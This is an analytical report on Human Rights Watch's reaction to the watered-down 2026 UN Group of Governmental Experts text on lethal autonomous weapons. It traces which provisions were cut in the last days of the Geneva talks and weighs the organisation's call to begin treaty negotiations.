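# Human Rights Watch's response to the weakened 2026 UN text on autonomous weapons

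## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and Human Rights Watch's part in them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN papers call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has led the work since 2017.

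The expert group's three-year mandate ended on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. No state objected to the final report, but Russia, the United States and some others had first insisted on cutting provisions that most governments supported. Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates and campaigns against abuses around the world, responded within days. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down" but still enough for states to start negotiating a treaty.

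### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mission includes promoting the law of war, describes the mechanism in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person first activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, radar signals or similar properties, and the system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon does not choose which object will trigger it, and probably will not know exactly when or where that will happen.

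Weapons of this kind have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, searches for and detects threats by itself and entered service in 1980, as Sari (2026) notes. Landmines also qualify under the ICRC's definition, which does not require artificial intelligence, because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off. A missile that steers itself and locks on to its target does not qualify if a person picked that target beforehand.

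The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human to approve. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that an autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision, while a decision-support system informs the person who makes one. Their example of a decision-support system is "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it.

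That safeguard can be weak, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Some equipment can also switch between human-controlled and autonomous operation. The American Patriot air-defence system leaves the decision to fire to its operator in manual mode and fires by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Even so, reports of civilian deaths after strikes that software recommended are not, on their own, evidence about autonomous weapons, and the Geneva text would not cover that software.

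Governments on opposite sides of the talks accept much the same core definition. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words as the ICRC, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* refers to systems that apply force on the basis of sensor processing rather than human input. Governments disagree about the definition's exact scope. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify targets as well as select and engage them, because they feared it would otherwise cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those who thought adding "identify" might narrow it too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it because it might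 exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy objects.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already covers these weapons without a new treaty. States in the talks have agreed for years that it applies to them in full. Three of its rules recur throughout the dispute.

- **Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
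- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon or time, and calling the attack off when the facts change.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers. It becomes a civilian object again once it returns to its ordinary route, though it looks the same to a sensor. A soldier who picks the bus as a target can check its status shortly before firing. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon with a target profile that fits the bus has to make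 the legal judgement in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and time it is active. Warships and military radars pose less of a problem because they remain military objects whatever happens between activation and strike. The ICRC would therefore confine the weapons to targets of that sort and ban their use against people. Several governments instead conclude from the same body of law that its existing rules are demanding enough.

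International human rights law also protects individuals against abuses by states, in peace and in war. It sets a stricter standard for policing than humanitarian law does for combat, allowing officers to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that an army buys for the battlefield may end up with police or border guards, and the ICRC thinks that their use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably be incompatible with human rights law. The Geneva talks have concentrated on armed conflict. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of the expert group from December of that year, tied human judgement and control to compliance with "international law, in particular" humanitarian law, which left room for the rest of international law.

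### A treaty built to grow, and a rule that lets one state stop it

The CCW consists of a framework of general provisions and a set of attached protocols, each dealing with a type of weapon. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five current protocols. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol, and a binding agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally become the sixth.

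Supporters of such an agreement have a precedent in the blinding-laser protocol of 1995, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, last updated in March 2025, lists 128 members of the convention, 111 of which had accepted the laser protocol. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine belong to the convention, but Iran and North Korea do not.

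The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. Human Rights Watch's dispatch of September 2026 calls the parties "voting members", which could mislead, because even a large majority cannot pass a proposal over an objection. The UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and in Geneva Russia's objection alone would have blocked it.

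Human Rights Watch has long seen the consensus rule as the main obstacle. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release on the General Assembly's first meeting about the weapons, named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that had most notably used consensus to block proposals for treaty negotiations. The rule is also useful, because any text adopted under it has at least the acquiescence of the states that are building the weapons.

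### From 2014 to the August draft

In 2018 and 2019 the expert group adopted eleven principles, including that humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can hold a machine to account. The Review Conference, held every five years to assess the convention, ended in December 2021 without opening negotiations and instead gave the group further work. By 2023 support was growing for what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others.

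In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task: to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", together with "other possible measures", "without prejudging its nature". Each part of this wording was a compromise. "Elements" are less developed than treaty text. An "instrument" could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and "without prejudging its nature" left that choice open. The group could "formulate" elements, but the parties did not give it what campaigners wanted most, a mandate to negotiate the text of an agreement.

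Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had thirty days of formal meetings, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. His later account of the process is in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The first session of 2024 gathered states' proposals. At the second, he presented a synthesis of them, which became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it as delegations argued. The draft of December 2025 had five parts, covering the definition, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and restrictions, precautions before and during deployment, and accountability. It opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a paragraph that looked settled could still be dropped in the last week.

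The wording on the human role took perhaps the most work. Some states had argued for "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term. In den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which most delegations came to accept during 2025, but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already requires such control, if only implicitly. The United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but denied that it was itself a legal requirement. Bruun and colleagues conclude that states were still deeply divided at the end of 2025, including over whether any new regulation was necessary.

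Even so, support for moving to negotiations grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces this growth from September 2025, when Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Another revision followed in June 2026, and on 7 July the secretariat circulated it inside a draft final report. This version is called the August draft because it was under discussion when the last session opened on 31 August, and it is the baseline for measuring the later cuts. On three days in August, In den Bosch had consulted delegations about possible compromises. According to the transcript of the opening meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he reminded them that they had the room for only thirty more hours and described their task as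 "nothing less, but also nothing more" than the mandate.

The elements are non-binding, as In den Bosch described them in a March 2026 report by ThePrint, and adopting them by consensus did not change that. To turn them into law, states would have to agree on a negotiating mandate, negotiate a text, adopt it and then join it one by one. The ICRC urged states to adopt the August draft and wanted it to serve as the basis for negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. When the group cut a safeguard in September, it changed the starting point for any later negotiations and showed which ideas some governments would not accept even in a document without legal force. The cut did not remove any protection for civilians that was already in force.

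### An observer with a campaign behind it

Human Rights Watch takes part in these meetings as an observer. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, lists the other observers as states outside the convention, international organisations and other civil society groups. Observers can make statements and lobby delegates. In den Bosch held a separate consultation with them on 24 June 2026. They cannot vote or object, and the inability to object matters more because decisions require consensus.

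Their access also depends on the goodwill of governments they criticise. At the opening of the final session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that non-governmental organisations did not politicise the work or make "any accusations against state parties". If they did, the Russian delegate said, the agreement on the rules would be void and the group would have to reconsider it. In den Bosch took note of the statement and moved on.

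Most of the organisation's influence therefore comes from outside the negotiations. It co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries that seeks a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch has also published on the subject with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic since 2012. Their joint 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, set out how the weapons threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the two organisations handed it out at the General Assembly meeting that May. Human Rights Watch also times its public appeals to the diplomatic calendar. It published *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) on 12 November, four days before the Review Conference that had to decide what would follow the expert group.

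This makes Human Rights Watch a well-informed source but also a party to the debate. Its figure of 76 states in favour of negotiations matches the count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, so the two are not independent sources. Its claims can also be stronger than its allies'. Mary Wareham, its deputy director for crisis, conflict and arms, said in May 2025 that autonomous weapons "will invariably violate" humanitarian and human rights law. The ICRC also wants a treaty, but it says armed forces already operate ship-defence guns and similar systems under limits meant to keep their use lawful.

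## What was removed from the draft in the last days of the talks

Most of the provisions whose absence campaigners later regretted were still in the text less than two days before the expert group finished. UNODA (2026) lists three versions of the group's report: the August draft, a revision that Robert in den Bosch, the chair, circulated on Thursday 3 September, and the final report. In den Bosch made some of the cuts in the Thursday revision to meet objections. The others followed between Thursday afternoon and the early hours of Saturday, largely in meetings that only the convention's parties could attend.

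Paragraph numbers shifted between versions, so the comparison below uses those of the August draft. The clause with the four technical words, for example, is 39(c) in that draft, but delegates called it 40(c) when they debated a parallel set of suggestions from In den Bosch. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch described the August draft around the start of the session. Human Rights Watch, In den Bosch and several governments described the final report after its adoption.

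| Subject | August draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (25) | A working characterisation | A working characterisation that turns on what a system "is capable of" |
| Prohibitions (31–34) | Cover weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires; one paragraph deals with manufacturing | Prohibitions remain, without the manufacturing paragraph |
| Applicable law (35) | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, or the law "applicable in armed conflict" (accounts differ) |
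| Human role (36) | "Human judgement and control", with detailed measures | "Control and human judgement", with fewer measures |
| Ethics (36) | A human can assess ethical considerations as well as legal duties | No reference |
| Target and mission parameters (36) | Only a human can change them | No such limit, according to France |
| Technical properties (39(c)) | Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | None of the four words |

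### Making and modifying the weapons

Human Rights Watch says the final version "removes references to design and development". The most substantial such cut was paragraph 34, the last of the draft's prohibitions, which covered manufacturing and related matters. Delegates disagreed about how absolute it should be. Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to match the "never under any circumstances" promise in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations transcript for 2 September. Australia could accept the paragraph if a later treaty spelled out exceptions for countermeasures, presumably so that armed forces could build a banned weapon to learn how to defeat it.

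In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on Thursday morning. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He added that the subject could return if states negotiate an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not insist on restoring the paragraph. The cut was therefore the chair's own compromise, made before the closed final day.

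The final report still covers some of what happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week that the report contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The report also appears to keep legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful, since Türkiye referred to a paragraph on them hours before the adoption.

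The text that delegates debated on 2 September would have required another review whenever a modification substantially changed how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but this requirement was later removed. France named reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should conduct them. Human Rights Watch does not list this cut, though it may matter more in practice than the lost references to design, because a software update can change a weapon's behaviour years after an army has bought it.

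### Which law applies

Paragraph 35 of the August draft tied the use of autonomous weapons to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty welcomed this wording because it left room for other branches of law, including human rights law. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh also named the rules on when states may use force, the responsibility of states for their wrongful acts, and international criminal law. Israel wanted the paragraph to mention only humanitarian law. The United States proposed a compromise, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

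Human Rights Watch probably overstates the change when it says the final report covers "only international humanitarian law". The British delegate had pointed out that the American wording was consistent with the convention's preamble, and In den Bosch said on Thursday that he had brought the paragraph into line with that preamble. He later told the United Nations preparatory committee that the final report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway's delegate understood the American wording to include human rights law, to the extent that it applies during a war.

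If Norway was right, the narrowing mainly affects policing, border control and other uses outside armed conflict. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch are concerned about those uses. But the convention applies to armed conflict, so a protocol attached to it might not have governed police use even under the wider wording.

### Ethics and the review of targets

All accounts agree that the reference to ethics was removed. Paragraph 36 of the August draft called for a "responsible chain of command", which Human Rights Watch described as allowing a human to assess an attack against both legal obligations and ethical considerations. Israel complained that the sub-paragraph mixed too many concepts and asked to keep only its first sentence. The Thursday revision appears to have put the opening in one sub-paragraph and the rest in another. The ethical part was gone by the time the text was adopted, and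 Panama publicly regretted its absence the following week.

The reference would have meant that someone in the chain of command could ask whether a lawful attack was also morally acceptable. It set no ethical standard and left each state to decide how to act on the answer.

The Washington Post reported one further cut on 26 September. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the newspaper's account, describes a deleted provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch does not list such a cut, and neither it nor the ICRC mentioned such a provision when describing the contents of the August draft. The provision would also have fitted badly with the subject of the talks, because a system that needs a person's approval for each target is closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon.

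Delegates had argued over a much weaker requirement. Ireland proposed that humans should remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control and could not work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control.

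Two other passages come closer to the Post's description. The first, from In den Bosch's suggestions, allowed humans to control a weapon indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of an attack, that it will comply with humanitarian law. Israel objected that this might require a human determination for each specific use. The second, a limit on changing target and mission parameters, was meant to stop a weapon from rewriting its own instructions without human authority. Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a sub-paragraph on mission parameters on Friday afternoon, but France listed the limit among the missing elements a week later, so it was probably removed during the last night. Neither passage required anyone to look at each target that the software found. Panama confirmed that some guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice had been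 removed, but the Post's word "review" probably overstates that guidance.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The four words in paragraph 39(c) come from engineering, and the British delegate noted on 2 September that none of those she discussed has a distinct legal meaning. As delegates and observers used the words, a state would have been expected to do roughly the following.

- A weapon is *predictable* if the people who deploy it can foresee what it will do and with what effects. The state would have had to find out, through tests and modelling, what the weapon was likely to attack in the conditions of its planned use, and keep it out of conditions in which nobody could tell.
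- A weapon is *reliable* if it performs as intended time after time. The state would have had to measure how often the weapon failed to recognise a target or struck the wrong object, and correct or withdraw a system that did so too often.
- A weapon is *traceable* if investigators can reconstruct how it reached a particular output. The British delegate stressed that the term concerns a system's life cycle, data and decision logic, and does not mean tracing an attack back to an accountable commander. The state would have had to keep records of training data, software versions and the weapon's operations.
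- A weapon is *explainable* if those who decide on its development and use can get an intelligible account of its behaviour. The state would have had to avoid, or restrict, systems whose choices even their engineers could not account for.

Predictability and reliability are easy to confuse. A weapon that correctly recognises a type of truck 99 times out of 100 is reliable, but its effects may still be unpredictable if the commander does not know how many such trucks will drive through the area or who will be standing beside them.

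The draft did not specify how much of each property, such as predictability or reliability, was enough. The ICRC described a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately" predictable and reliable. In den Bosch's suggestions dropped that qualifier. Australia, France and Singapore asked to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", while the United Arab Emirates continued to ask what standard applied. Ukraine considered the clause common sense, since any responsible commander wants a weapon that works as expected. Support for the exact wording was weaker. The United Kingdom did not object to the idea of traceability but preferred to mention only explainability.

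Observers noticed in January 2026 that some of the words were missing from the rolling text, so their removal in the last days of the talks was the second that year. Also in January, In den Bosch presented his latest changes in an online consultation, which Acheson (2026) reports on in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Lauren Barnard asked states to delete an introductory phrase that presented the measures in that part of the text as "in addition to their legal obligations", because the coalition wanted the measures to become binding.

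All four words were in the August draft, and In den Bosch kept the disputed terms again on Thursday 3 September. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and added wording to clarify what they meant in this context. The terms were removed little more than a day and a half later.

Some of the substance of the deleted wording probably survived elsewhere in the draft. According to the United Nations transcript, Utrecht University's delegate, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, told the meeting on 2 September that the draft would preserve most of the ideas elsewhere even if states could not agree on the clause. Paragraph 32, for example, already reflected the idea of predictability. It prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and it was still in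 the text on Friday afternoon.

The ICRC, however, had treated paragraphs 32 and 39(c) as a pair. Paragraph 32 prohibits commanders from using weapons with unforeseeable effects, while 39(c) required states to make sure that their weapons were predictable in the first place. Without 39(c), more depends on the person who activates the weapon.

The final report keeps explainability and reliability in weaker forms. In den Bosch says it requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. But a commander may understand that a weapon will attack radars within a given area without being able to learn why it chose one radar and ignored another. On reliability, the August draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". France listed the technical characteristics of tests among the elements missing from the final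 report.

Traceability fared worst. The Utrecht delegate called it the concept least represented in the rest of the draft and proposed adding a sentence that states should keep records such as operational logs. Nobody who described the final report mentioned such a sentence.

### What remained

The definition in paragraph 25 remained in the text, and In den Bosch interpreted it broadly before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the Friday afternoon meeting that the words "is capable of" govern "the whole of what follows". On this reading, a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The Patriot's auto-fire mode would therefore bring it under the definition, even if its crew usually decides whether to fire.

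In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the group themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they specify only a class of objects, such as tanks, and let the system choose which ones to strike, the weapon still falls within the definition. This distinction partly addresses the concern about guided missiles.

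No delegation challenged this interpretation when In den Bosch invited comments, although Türkiye said it regarded the definition as descriptive and open to later revision. The interpretation carries less weight than the paragraph itself because it is a chair's statement, preserved in a machine-made transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record. A government could dispute the interpretation in future negotiations.

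The final report also kept the human role, but changed the August draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had argued that the older phrase could suggest continuous human supervision of a weapon while it operates. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it would suggest that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. Norway called the reversal "a major concession", but was willing to consider it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the meaning of human control. According to Italy, the final report recognises that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly, so they can exercise some of it beforehand through a weapon's settings and the limits on its mission.

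Several of the practical measures in paragraph 36 seem to have stayed in the text. The August draft listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, as well as the ability to deactivate a weapon. None of the governments that complained about the outcome said these had been removed, and In den Bosch says the final report includes measures for exercising control. His August suggestions, made before the session began, left out a limit on the number of engagements, meaning how many times a weapon may attack before somebody has to authorise it again. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to put it back.

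The prohibitions kept their basic structure. Human Rights Watch confirms that the final report restricts systems that cannot comply with international law, and France says it preserves the two-tier approach. Earlier versions of the rolling text had also included the ICRC's preferred restriction to targets that are always military, but this was already missing from the August draft, before the September cuts.

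### The final day and its date

At midday on Thursday, many delegations thought they had nearly finished. South Korea's delegate said the group was "actually there", and Canada and France were ready to accept the revised text as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and warned that more deletions could endanger the package. The United States spoke of a "technical exercise" in stating the law correctly, while Russia wanted more fine-tuning and time to examine the new wording.

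US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, according to Prokerala's summary of the Post's account, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had been told to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese report on the same article, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

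The public record supports much of this. UNODA lists no formal session on Friday morning, and in the afternoon In den Bosch sent the parties to a separate room to finish the text from 7.30 that evening. Austria later complained to the United Nations preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations. The Post is the only source for the numbers of lawyers and hours. Closed meetings were also less unusual than the account suggests, because In den Bosch had already held parties-only consultations on Tuesday and Wednesday evening.

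Two delegations could not delete anything by themselves, but they could withhold their agreement until the others gave way because they preferred a shorter text to none.

Sources give different dates for the adoption because the talks finished late. The parties had authorised the group to meet until Friday 4 September. Before the evening session, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while formally remaining on its last permitted day. He therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday 5 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, also gives Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement.

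## Human Rights Watch's position: a weakened text that should still open negotiations

During the talks, Human Rights Watch tried to prevent the cuts to the text. Within two days of the adoption, it was recommending the weakened text as a starting point for a treaty. It made public statements about the text on 1, 7 and 26 September 2026. Its standard for an acceptable text appears to drop between the first two statements, and the warning in the third sounds graver than either.

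### The statements of 1, 7 and 26 September

Bonnie Docherty, senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch and a lecturer at Harvard Law School, spoke for the organisation on the second day of the expert group's final session. She urged states to adopt the August draft "in either its current form or a stronger one" and warned that settling for less would "undo the progress" of twelve years of discussion and three years of drafting. She asked them to keep the detailed measures on the human role, the wider reference to international law and the four technical properties, along with references to preventing bias and measures to promote accountability. She said states should "hold their ground" and then adopt a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference.

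In its dispatch of 7 September, published after states had made concessions, Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It credited the report with characterising the weapons, affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricting systems that cannot comply. It said the report had lost references to design and development, the wider body of law, ethics and the four technical properties. It did not mention the passages on bias and accountability, so it is unclear from the dispatch whether they survived. Human Rights Watch still considered the text "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". By its count, a record 76 states supported launching them.

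The dispatch also complains that the changes narrowed "the scope of the treaty", although no treaty existed yet.

On 26 September the Washington Post quoted Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms in Human Rights Watch's crisis, conflict and arms division. As reproduced by NV, she said "it could mean machines can make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". She called the practical impact "stark" and predicted "more civilian harm, less accountability and a faster slide into riskier, automated warfare".

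NV's article doesn't make clear what "it" refers to. 凤凰网 made the warning conditional on the rules being too weak, and the news agency IANS reported it as being about weaker rules and the loss of "effective" human control. These summaries suggest that Coyle was describing the consequences of weak rules in general, not predicting the effects of the September document alone.

Coyle spoke of "harm", which Human Rights Watch used to cover death, injury and the destruction of civilian objects in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June. Her prediction could therefore come true through injuries and destroyed homes even if the number of civilians killed stayed the same.

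The final report cannot directly cause what Coyle warns about because, like the August draft, it is not legally binding. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) told the chair that negotiations were needed to create a legally binding instrument "that has a real-world impact". Coyle's warning makes most sense if it is about a future treaty that inherits the gaps, or about armed forces that come to treat the weakened text as the accepted standard.

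Human Rights Watch had explained its reasons for such fears in a March commentary, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It argued that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot read subtle signs of human intention. This matters most where fighters wear no uniform and soldiers have to judge people by their behaviour. The commentary also argued that opaque and unpredictable systems would make it hard to hold operators or developers responsible.

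The "slide" in its title referred to events in Washington. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic placed on military use of its products, including a ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons. According to the commentary, a January Pentagon memo also apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The June briefing describes a more gradual process, in which states get used to less human judgement and the standard of civilian protection falls with it. But the briefing covers decision-support systems, including four digital tools Israel has used in Gaza, and expressly leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty.

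### A floor for negotiations and a finished rule

Taken literally, Human Rights Watch's statements of 1 and 7 September conflict. On 1 September, Docherty said that anything less than the August draft would undo the progress made. States adopted a weaker text, but on 7 September the organisation judged that enough progress remained to form the basis of a treaty.

The two statements are largely consistent if they address different decisions. On 1 September delegations could still choose what to put in the text, and Docherty was asking them for the best version they could achieve. By 7 September they no longer had that choice, and the next decision was whether to open negotiations. To start negotiations, a text needs only an agreed subject, a basic structure and some common ground on the role of humans. The three gains in the dispatch correspond closely to these. Negotiators can propose the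 missing safeguards again later, whereas anything omitted from a finished treaty stays out unless states agree to amend it.

Human Rights Watch had drawn this distinction well before the cuts, when it told the chair in January that the rolling text was "a good basis for negotiations, not an end in itself". In her speech, Docherty wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people and the text to refer explicitly to human rights law. The August draft did neither, but she said these changes "can wait for negotiations". Even before the cuts, then, the organisation was ready to negotiate from a text that lacked two of its main demands.

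Her warning about undoing progress is harder to defend. No paragraph of the August draft had reached consensus, so states did not take back anything they had formally agreed. They did lose a bargaining position. Governments that want the word "traceable" will have to argue for its return in future negotiations, whereas in August its opponents had to argue for its removal. This is a real setback, but smaller than losing twelve years' work. The dispatch itself used milder language, saying that the final report does not "fully reflect" the progress achieved.

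Human Rights Watch also never said how weak a text would have to be before it stopped being a sufficient foundation, which makes its verdict of 7 September difficult to test. A text without any requirement of human control would presumably have failed, but the organisation did not commit itself even to that. It also had a tactical reason to be generous, since calling the text inadequate would have given treaty opponents an argument for several more years of discussion.

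The phrase "sufficient foundation" also echoes a 2025 statement, quoted in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, in which 42 countries called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Their judgement does not necessarily apply to the shorter report of September 2026. The argument for starting negotiations is still reasonable, because waiting would not have restored the deleted provisions.

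Coyle's warning is consistent with the dispatch. If weak rules lead to harm, states have a reason to negotiate stronger ones, and the September text is dangerous mainly if they settle for it. Human Rights Watch maintained this position before the Review Conference, warning on 12 November that failure to take decisive action would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to advancing military technology.

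### What the organisation wants in a treaty

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Docherty wrote for Human Rights Watch, gives the fullest account of the organization's demands. It proposes a treaty with three main obligations.

The first is a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The duty would apply to states' conduct rather than to a particular type of machine, so a government could not escape it by building something the drafters had not foreseen. It would also guide the interpretation of every other clause.

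The expert group never adopted the word "meaningful". In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) called the group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a "related concept" and welcomed the chair's work on it. In the final report, control and human judgement serve to ensure compliance with the law, so a government could argue that a weapon that complied without them would not need them. Human Rights Watch, however, wants control to be an obligation in its own right, which would rule out that argument.

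The second obligation is a ban on developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that target people. The final report partly covers this by restricting weapons that cannot comply with the law, but it does not ban weapons that target people.

Such a ban would prohibit, for example, a drone that searches an area for people and attacks those who match its target profile. Missile defences such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome fire at objects, so they would probably remain legal under the treaty's other rules. Human Rights Watch objects to the target profile itself because it would use weight, heat or sound as a stand-in for a person, which the organisation calls "digital dehumanization".

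*A Hazard to Human Rights* argues that human dignity requires whoever takes a life to understand its value, which a machine cannot do. This objection would remain even if the weapons never hit the wrong person, so a government that judges weapons by their results will probably find it unconvincing.

One objection is that artillery crews also kill people they never see, without weighing each life. On this point, Human Rights Watch relies on Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who wrote that a human being "somewhere" has to take the decision to use lethal force and bear responsibility for it. But a human being also activates an autonomous weapon, so the dispute is over whether it is enough for that person to decide that the weapon may attack any fighters it finds in a valley that afternoon, or whether somebody has to decide to attack a particular group of fighters at a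 particular moment.

The demand for a ban on targeting people has continued after the September talks. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December, argued that states urgently need to return to such a ban.

The third obligation would regulate all autonomous weapons that the treaty did not ban. *A Hazard to Human Rights* divides the possible rules into three groups:

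- **Decision-making:** operators must understand how the system works.
- **Technology:** the system must be predictable and reliable, and the operator must be able to intervene.
- **Operations:** the state must limit the area, the duration and the types of target.

The September cuts fell most heavily on the technological rules, while the operational limits and the requirement to understand a weapon's likely effects seem to have survived. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the expert group in March, described users' functional understanding of a system as a key part of meaningful human control. It also urged states to keep every element of the text that served such control. An operator who knows how a weapon is supposed to work, but not how reliably it does so, has only part of that functional understanding.

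### Why human rights law matters for policing and borders

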